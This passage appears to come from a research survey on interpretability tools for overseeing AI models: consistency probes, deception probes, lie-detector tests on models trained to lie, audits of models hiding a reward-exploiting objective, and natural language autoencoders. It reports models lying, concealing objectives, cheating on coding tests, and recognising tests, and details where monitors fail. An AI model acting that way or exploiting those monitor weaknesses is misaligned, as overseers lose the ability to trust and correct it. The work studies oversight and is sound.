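2. Subtract the average "yes" activations from every "yes" version and the average "no" activations from every "no" version, to remove the effect of the words themselves.
3. Fit a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

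The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. A more relevant test put a series of wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations still held better answers than it gave. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so this result depends largely on UnifiedQA.

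*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) then proved that the formula does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter q, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes (h − h)² = 0 and the second becomes min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, so a probe that detects the letter q gets a perfect score.

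The property the method finds therefore depends on what is prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts about film reviews. CCS and two simpler methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many CCS runs sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This resembles the human simulator, since the methods found what a character believes.

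The models in both studies are long out of date, but the proof does not depend on the model. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that CCS implicitly assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed.

Labels can make the search easier. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. When the models gave a wrong answer, probes in the middle layers usually still gave the correct one. This supports the idea that activations can contradict an output, at least when researchers planted the error and could label it.

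### Learning from known lies

A deception probe learns from examples of honest and deceptive answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known ones. For one, they gave a model true facts, half with an instruction to be honest and half with an instruction to be dishonest, and trained the probe to tell the two conditions apart from the model's activations. They set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers and reported that it caught 96% of the deceptive answers in a set of role-play scenarios. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code had calculated the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole answers. When they corrected this, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

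The simplest probe of this kind subtracts the average activations of the honest examples, m_H, from those of the deceptive ones, m_D. An answer with activations z then gets the score

z·(m_D − m_H) = (average of z·x over the deceptive examples) − (average of z·x over the honest examples).

So the probe measures similarity to examples. It flags an answer if the model represents it more like the known lies than like the known honest answers. Many deception probes use logistic regression instead, which gives each training example its own weight, much as the decomposition by Yeh and colleagues does. Either way, we have to ask in what respect the answers are similar.

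The training data can make this respect quite different from honesty. Suppose a model represents each answer with two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer follows its instructions and −1 if it does not, and the second is 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false. A true fact is at (1, 1) after an instruction to be honest, and at (−1, 1) after an instruction to be dishonest, because stating the truth disobeys that instruction. Subtracting the first point from the second gives (−2, 0), which measures disobedience and ignores truth. An obedient falsehood at (1, −1) scores −2 and a disobedient truth at (−1, 1) scores 2, so the probe wrongly rates the truth as more dishonest than the falsehood.

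von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that real probes behave much like this. In one test, they asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and required the answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is false but follows it.

In another test, language models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers first compared each character's false answers with true answers the model gave as an ordinary assistant. A probe could pass this comparison just by recognising the prompt that set up the character, so they also placed both answers after that prompt. The table shows each probe's AUC for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones in Llama 3.3.

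| Training examples for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts with honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
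| Facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer falsely (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe so that following instructions would not predict truth in its training data. Its perfect score on the bracket test is therefore unsurprising, and its success with the characters is better evidence. They expect that other misleading features remain. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the bracket test and two similar ones, but its AUC with the characters was only 0.17.

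A lie can even use exactly the same words as an honest answer. In the test with hazardous questions, Llama replied "I do not know the answer." 190 times, and 78 of these replies were lies. Al Zami and colleagues tried directions they had built from a model playing deceptive and honest characters, but these mostly tracked the wording. One direction, built by contrasting characters who falsely claim ignorance with honest ones, flagged nearly every "I do not know", true or false.

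They had more success with a direction for whether the model knows an answer. They asked the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, wrote the same denial into its reply to both, and compared the activations. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The direction may partly reflect the questions' topics, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

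None of these detectors is reliable enough to use alone. When Al Zami and colleagues set the thresholds to flag 1% of honest answers in each dataset, the best of six detectors caught at most 47% of the lies on any model. If 100 of 100,000 answers were lies, a detector with that hit rate would catch 47 of them and also flag 999 honest answers, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct.

An overseer might do better with a separate probe for each type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved on the baseline AUC by 0.032. Using the best probe for each type of deception raised the improvement to 0.108, but the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results. In experiments with synthetic data, probes matched to the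 type of deception often beat the baseline even when the researchers chose them in advance. The overseer would still need to know which type to expect.

### Was the model lying?

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need answers that are definitely lies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have such examples, and describe several ways an apparent lie can turn out to be something else.

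A model may deceive by reflex, as a stick insect deceives birds without trying to. If developers fine-tune a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, it may learn only to respond to the name. To find out whether it aims to mislead Alice, researchers would have to change what she seems to believe and see whether the model adapts.

An apparent deception might also be fiction. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but also described its own posture and expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

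The prompt might instead have changed the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini believed the prompt, it was not lying when it said "I am Qwen".

Testing for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent avoids some of these difficulties, but researchers must still establish what the model believes. They can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but a detector tested only on lies that a model spells out in its reasoning may miss other lies.

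Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, used this approach to build 13 models that lie. They trained one, for example, to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. If the user then asks about their gender, it replies that it has no information. Cooney and colleagues kept only answers where the chain of thought showed the belief. They also checked that the models used the belief in new situations, and the gender models based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78% of cases.

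This directly tests the argument about the clinic. The model acts on the user's gender, so it must represent that gender, but it denies knowing it. The detectors still did badly. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie by a prompt | Models trained to lie |
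|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Both probes still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they ranked a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. But the thresholds no longer suited these models. The activations held some evidence of lying, but an overseer could not use it to judge a single answer with confidence.

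To find out why performance fell, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the same secret about gender. The "Did you lie?" probe worked well on this model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop. Training can change what a probe can detect in a model's activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe did no better than chance even on the prompted model, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie.

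A separate language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible there. Cooney and colleagues describe a more general circularity. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first detect its real belief, which is a form of lie detection. Lies that nobody can detect never enter the test, so the results may overstate how well the lies that matter most can be detected.

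Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 models that a prompt had told to lie. The models had 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all the detectors worked better on the more capable ones. The researchers conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one tool among several, but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Looking for a hidden objective

An overseer can also search for the hidden behaviour without first proving what the model believes. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who did not know this to investigate the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The successful teams' methods included analysing the training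 data, examining the model's internal features and trying to trick it into revealing its behaviour. Because they combined these methods, the result does not show how much analysing the training data contributed.

Human audits are hard to repeat because people who know the answer cannot look for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

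With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tools needed no access to activations. One had a helper model write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Another had the suspect model write messages as if it were the user, which raised success to 53.2%.

Tools that used activations helped much less. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse on average. The least successful tool added a direction for honesty to the model's activations and showed the agent the changed replies. Success fell to 22.3%, partly because models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues based their main models on Llama 3.3, which makes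 false confessions even without special training. Cooney and colleagues found that it falsely confessed to four of these behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

One behaviour shows why the choice of inputs matters. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the tools that used activations helped. Several of those tools, including an explainer model, read activations from 50 general prompts, which would be unlikely to trigger the favouritism. But when the suspect model wrote the user's messages, the users said they worked at Anthropic, as in its training data. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models trained less strongly against confessing.

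Internal features did help in some cases. For a model biased against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and the agent's success rose from 1 of 16 attempts to 8. However, two of the tools that used only prompts reached 15.

The agent also had to recognise what the features meant. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

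## Does it help to put activations into words?

An overseer who sees only a nearest neighbour has to guess what the two cases have in common, which a description in words could make explicit. But the words usually come from examples that the model treats as similar, or from another language model with its own knowledge.

### Labelling a feature from its top examples

The older method starts with a direction v in a model's activations. Researchers run many texts through the model, compute the dot product of v with the activations at each token, and collect the texts where the dot product is largest. A person or a language model then writes a label for them. If the top tokens are "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the label might be "city names". This explanation still relies on the model's own notion of similarity, because the model's activations determine which texts are grouped together, and the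 label only adds a guess about what they share.

The directions often come from a sparse autoencoder, like the one Bhalla and colleagues used. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of one feature. Training reduces the error of the sum while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. One public set for the language model Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times as many as the layer has activations.

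A label can fit every top example and still be wrong. In the arthritis network's training set, the images that most activate the first coordinate all have a tag and all show arthritis, so "arthritis" describes them as well as "hospital tag" does. Only other kinds of patients separate the two labels:

| Patient | First coordinate | Expected if the label is "hospital tag" | Expected if the label is "arthritis" |
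|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged, arthritic | 3 | High | High |
| Untagged, healthy | 0 | Low | Low |
| Tagged, healthy | 3 | High | Low |
| Untagged, arthritic | 0 | Low | High |

The training set contains only the first two kinds, and both labels predict the coordinate perfectly on those. In a set with equal numbers of all four kinds, "hospital tag" still has a correlation of 1 with the coordinate, while "arthritis" has a correlation of 0.

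Bolukbasi and colleagues described a similar problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The sentences that most activated a single neuron seemed to share one pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another. Anyone who had looked at only one dataset would have confidently given the neuron too simple a label.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a check similar to the model randomization test that Hanawa and colleagues used. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. Automated scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still gives different words different activations, so some of its features will respond to particular words and be easy to label. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that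 the model has learned the concept named by the label.

### Training a model to describe a vector

Labelling features one at a time takes a lot of work, and an activation vector may contain something that no feature captures. An explainer model takes the vector itself as input and writes a description. A language model normally first turns each token of its prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers put a placeholder token in the explainer's prompt, replace its embedding with the activation vector, and ask the explainer what the vector represents.

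Without training, the answers are often poor. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tuned explainers on sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B and their existing labels. They kept the target model fixed and trained a separate copy of it, or a different model, to produce the labels. If the explainer's activations had a different length from the target's, they also trained a matrix to translate one into the other.

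The explainers were tested in two ways. For features left out of training, a language model judged how closely each description matched the existing label. Whole activation vectors have no labels, so a "simulator" model read the description and predicted how strongly the vector would respond to each token of a text. The score for this second test was the correlation between the predicted and real responses. The table gives both scores multiplied by 100.

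| Source of the description | Match with feature labels | Simulator score, whole activation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (another company's model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation matrix starts random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, translation matrix trained first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
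| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The nearest-feature method is a similarity-based explanation in words, since it finds the training feature with the largest dot product and reuses its label. The trained copy of Llama did much better, so it had learned more than how to look up the closest label. It also needed far less data, reaching 71% of its final label-matching score with 1,024 features per layer, under 1% of the total.

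Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own workings, meaning they can explain themselves better than other models can. But in the table, the earlier version of Llama did as well as the target, while a much larger model from the same family did worse. This suggests a slightly different conclusion, that performance depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. When the large model started with a matrix already trained to translate between its activations and the target's, its score on whole activation vectors rose from 12.6 to 33.8, which was still below the nearest-feature method.

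### What counted as a correct description?

The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public library of features. A score of 76.2 therefore means that the explainer's explanations usually match those labels, including any that are wrong. The simulator gave the labels themselves a score of 43.3, slightly below the 45.1 it gave the explainer trained on them. Belinda Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in the labels.

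The simulator doesn't remove the difficulty, because it learned from Neuronpedia labels too. It also measures only whether a description predicts which texts activate a vector. If tags and arthritis always occurred together in the test texts, the description "arthritis" would get a perfect score. Neither score shows what the model does with the vector, so a description could be accurate even if the vector never affects an answer.

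Two further experiments used a better standard. In one, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B". The researchers removed the hint, recorded whether Qwen's answer changed and to what, and trained Qwen and Llama to predict this. Qwen's predictions were exactly right in 83.4% of cases, and Llama's in 58.1%. Without training, Qwen was right in only 8.9%, and it rarely predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. In the other experiment, the explainers predicted the effect of replacing some of Qwen's activations with those from a different sentence. Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%.

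Here the correct answer comes from an experiment on the model, so a plausible but false explanation scores lower. The hint closely parallels the hospital tag, since an overseer of the arthritis network would want to know whether the diagnosis changes when the tag is removed. But an overseer who already suspects the tag can test this by removing it. The result also doesn't show that Qwen reads its own activations, because the explainer in the hint experiment received only text and could have worked out how it would answer the question if the hint were removed.

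### An explainer that already knows the answer

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Millicent Li, Alberto Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues asked whether explainers need the activations at all. They tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts an activation vector into a model without training it further, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the explainer to answer questions about activations. In the main tests, the explainer and the target were the same model.

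LIT and Patchscopes were both compared with a baseline in which the same model read only the original text and answered the question. For Llama, LIT was right 64% of the time on average, Patchscopes 38%, and the text-only baseline 64%. For Ministral, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. High scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence that an explainer can reveal anything beyond the text.

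The explainer might even be recovering the text from the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues had shown that activations can contain enough information to recover a prompt. Millicent Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the text from one layer's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which again averaged 64%.

To separate the target's knowledge from the explainer's, they fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people and asked explainers about each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. There were three versions of the biographies:

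- In the first, the attributes fitted the person's name in a stereotyped way. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, though an untrained model could also guess some countries from the names.
- In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's score for countries fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned.
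- In the third, the names and attributes were fantasy words. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

The reverse test provides stronger evidence. Millicent Li and colleagues taught the explainer a set of fantasy facts but left the target unchanged. An explainer that only translated the target's activations would have scored zero, because the target had never seen these facts. LIT scored between 12% and 45%. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers were probably guesses, but even those used words that only the explainer had learned.

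The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. A model can have learned a person's favourite food without representing it every time the person's name appears. In a related test with 200 fantasy people, a probe trained directly on the activations was only 18% to 38% accurate. The activations may have held little of this information, in which case no explainer could have extracted much from them.

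### Near copies and strangers

An explainer that closely resembles the target can read its activations but may share its mistakes. Suppose someone trains an explainer on the arthritis network's two numbers, using a radiologist's labels for the original training patients. It learns to describe (3, 0.9) as "arthritis" and (0, 0.1) as "healthy". Given the tagged healthy patient at (3, 0.1), it will probably write "arthritis", because it inherits the network's spacing between patients.

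A model with different training might not make the same mistake, but it could fill the gaps with information from its training. A medical language model that infers "arthritis" from the same two numbers might add that the joint space has narrowed, which often happens in arthritis but isn't recorded in either number.

The evidence suggests that closeness offers little protection from this second danger. In most of the tests by Millicent Li and colleagues, the explainer and the target started as the same model, yet the explainer still supplied its own facts. An explainer that started as a different model could hardly read the target's activations. After training with LIT to read Llama's activations, Ministral answered between 0% and 20% of the questions in each category correctly, compared with 41% to 84% for Llama.

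Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that near copies have an advantage because a model computes in its own representational space, which a different model must first learn to translate. They see the advantage as a consequence of the architecture, not as evidence of introspection. They make this argument in one paragraph and don't test it, but it fits the results for the earlier Llama and for the translation matrix. It would also explain why a near copy can read the target well without being any better at judging whether the target is right.

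Asking a model directly about itself has a related problem. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that some Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers had added a concept's direction to their activations. Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern in two open models, then added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt saying the model was obsessed with some topic. The models often reported an injected thought in those trials too. They could not reliably distinguish the two cases even when "the prompt was manipulated" was an available answer, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

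### Asking questions about activations

Explainers that answer questions are convenient for an overseer who knows what to look for. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) call them activation oracles. To train one, researchers can take a conversation in which an instruction fixed some property of the model's replies, remove the instruction, and ask the oracle about that property, giving it only the activations from the rest of the conversation. They know the correct answer because they wrote the instruction. The oracle answers questions better if researchers first train it to reproduce the text that led to an activation vector.

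An oracle's answer can depend on the question as well as the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question could move scores by 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle invented a theory about memorable brand names. The researchers point out that a question gives the oracle something to build a story around. If an overseer asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible answer without reading the activations.

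### Rebuilding the activations from the words

The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, needs neither labels nor questions. It contains two language models, both of which start as copies of the target:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector h and writes a short text z about it.
2. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to rebuild the vector. Call its attempt ĥ.
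3. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to a small squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

If the text leaves out something important, the reconstructor should be unable to rebuild it. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation vector. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Anthropic's autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

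This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early training runs produced garbled text as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This brought the measure to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training began. They acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, and the later descriptions kept the summaries' style. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

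Good reconstruction still allows the arthritis network's mistake. In a training set with equal numbers of patients at (3, 0.9) and (0, 0.1), the average is (1.5, 0.5) and the average squared distance from it is 1.5² + 0.4² = 2.41. Suppose the verbaliser describes the tagged healthy patient at (3, 0.1) as "arthritis" and the reconstructor returns (3, 0.9). The squared error is 0.64, about 27% of 2.41. An autoencoder that made an error this large on every patient would still score 0.73, within the range of Anthropic's. (Anthropic also rescales all activation vectors to the same length, which this example leaves out.)

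The measure also gives more weight to features that take up more variance. A description could leave out the hard feature that Lampinen and colleagues' networks relied on and score only about 0.05 lower, because that feature took up about 5% of the variance.

### How far to trust the descriptions

Some claims in these descriptions are easy to check because they concern the text the model was reading, and many of these are false. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Claims were more likely to be true if they concerned the general theme rather than details, or if they recurred at several nearby tokens. The false claims were usually related to the passage, as we would expect if the verbaliser fills gaps from its own knowledge.

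The reconstructor helps a little to tell true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims. All these checks are of claims about the text. If a description includes the claim that the model suspects a trick, an overseer has nothing comparable to check it against.

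Researchers can test such claims by changing the activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related words to match. They turned both versions back into activation vectors and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then usually stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time. Because the test can fail, its partial success is better evidence of a plan to end with "rabbit" than the description alone.

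In another case, the descriptions led researchers to a cause of an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answering English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it, and in one conversation they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. This suggested that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

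The descriptions can also suggest what a model suspects but does not write. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, the descriptions showed signs that Claude knew it was taking a test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. On its own, this comparison is open to Millicent Li and colleagues' objection, because the verbaliser might be recognising the benchmark problems itself. In a better test, the researchers kept the prompts the same and either added a direction for "this is a test" to Claude's activations or subtracted it. Signs of suspicion became more common when they added the direction and less common when they subtracted it. They conclude that the measure is useful for comparing situations, but that 26% should not be read as Claude's actual degree of belief.

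### Does it matter that the explainer is a copy?

An audit of a deliberately misaligned model shows how shared knowledge can help. The model was a version of the one that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study, and it put chocolate in recipes because the study listed this as something reward models prefer. An AI agent had to find the motive behind such habits. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools.

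The autoencoder's own training texts did not mention the study, but both of its halves began as copies of the misaligned model, which had been trained on texts about it. Some descriptions even named the study. The activations may have contained this information, or the verbaliser may have added it from the earlier training, as LIT had added fantasy facts. Autoencoders trained on a later layer had the same earlier training, but their descriptions mentioned particular habits and not reward models, which suggests that the activations mattered.

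The source of the words matters little for this audit. If the verbaliser remembered the study, it did so because the misaligned model had learned about it, which is what the agent needed to discover. The source matters much more when an overseer asks why the model gave a particular answer, because a memory that played no part in the answer could look like its cause.

A verbaliser copied from a model could also share that model's tendency to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may be honest even when the model it describes is not, because training rewards it for describing everything in the activations. This is plausible, but the verbaliser loses little reward when it omits a feature that is faint in the activations, as a concealed motive could be.

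Simpler tools leave less room for invention. A probe or a sparse autoencoder reads activations with little more than weighted sums, so it cannot produce a made-up explanation, although someone still has to interpret the result. Another of Anthropic's methods, the Jacobian lens, uses a single matrix to translate a layer's activations into words from the model's vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of activations that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. It is better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it produces separate words, whereas a natural-language autoencoder writes sentences.

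Anthropic has a growing need for tools that translate activations into text because its models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason for the team's shift towards safety work with nearer-term uses. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A natural language autoencoder also writes hundreds of tokens about each activation vector, so applying it to every token of a conversation becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. In one safety test, Claude wrote openly that it suspected a test, but the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and the descriptions of those tokens often did not mention the suspicion.

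## Does an outside measure of similarity break the circle?

An overseer could choose neighbours using a measure of similarity that the model did not learn, such as a radiologist's judgement of which X-rays look alike. An outside measure can conflict with the model's own, so it can provide evidence that the model's similarities cannot. But neighbours chosen this way may have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

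Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, give the example of a network that distinguishes butterflies from moths, but whose nearest neighbours can look quite unlike the input to people. A second model, trained only to imitate human judgements of similarity, would find more convincing neighbours. Liu and colleagues call using those neighbours to explain the first network's prediction "persuasion rather than justification", because the second model played no part in that prediction.

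How misleading an outside measure is depends on which cases are searched. Suppose an overseer looks for the case most similar to the tagged healthy patient, using a radiologist's measure that compares only signs of disease. If the search covers only arthritic patients, it returns the one with the mildest disease, which makes the wrong diagnosis look reasonable. If it covers everyone, it returns the untagged healthy patient, which contradicts the network's diagnosis. That result gives the overseer a second opinion about the patient but doesn't explain why the network made its diagnosis.

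Comparing the two measures can reveal more than using either alone. The two healthy patients are identical by the radiologist's measure, but their squared distance in the network is 9, so something other than disease must separate them. An overseer who puts the two X-rays side by side has a good chance of finding the tag.

### Why no measure is neutral

If we count everything that two cases have in common, without favouring any feature, all pairs come out equally similar. Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969 and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

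We can check this with three patients. Any property divides them into those who have it and those who do not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible properties:

| Property | Tagged, arthritic | Untagged, healthy | Tagged, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has the tag | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is healthy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has both the tag and arthritis, or neither | Yes | Yes | No |
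| Has arthritis | Yes | No | No |
| Has no tag | No | Yes | No |
| Has the tag but not arthritis | No | No | Yes |
| Is not a patient | No | No | No |

Every pair shares exactly two properties, one of which is being a patient. The other is the tag for the two tagged patients, health for the two healthy ones, and "has both the tag and arthritis, or neither" for the remaining pair. Logic alone gives us no reason to leave out this last property, even though it sounds contrived. With n different cases there are 2ⁿ properties, and any two cases share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because a shared property must be true of both cases but can be true or false of each of the other n − 2.

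Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* examines two ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to deny that every combination of properties is itself a real property. David Armstrong, for example, accepted properties of the form "A and B" but not "A or B". But A is logically equivalent to "A, or both A and B". Blumson shows that Armstrong's rules therefore leave each thing with only one property, so no two things resemble each other at all.

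Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and give some more weight than others. Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural, while Goodman thought a property's importance depends on us.

The arthritis network gives the tag a weight of 3, and the radiologist gives it 0. Zero is better for diagnosing arthritis but useless for working out which hospital took the X-ray. An outside measure replaces the model's weights with somebody else's, so an overseer needs a reason to trust the new weights for the task.

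### Human judgements of similarity

People are the most obvious source of other weights. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, collected ten similarity ratings for every pair of images in six sets of 120 and compared them with dot products between neural networks' representations of the images. The best network accounted for 58% of the variance in the ratings for animals, but only 19% for furniture. Its representations mostly lacked the clear groups and subgroups that people saw.

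Peterson and colleagues then gave each of the network's features its own weight, so that the similarity of images i and j became

s(i, j) = Σ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ,

where fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for image i. They chose the weights that best matched the ratings. On pairs of images that they had not used for fitting, the share of variance rose to 84% for animals and 67% for furniture. When the individual images were new as well, it was 74% and 35%.

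This is the same kind of change as lowering the weight of the hospital tag. But weights that suit one kind of image may not suit another. Weights fitted to fruit accounted for only 14% of the variance for animals, much less than the network did without reweighting. Fitting them to several kinds of image at once worked much better. Reweighting also cannot restore a distinction that the network has dropped, so no choice of weights would make the arthritis network's representation reveal a bone tumour.

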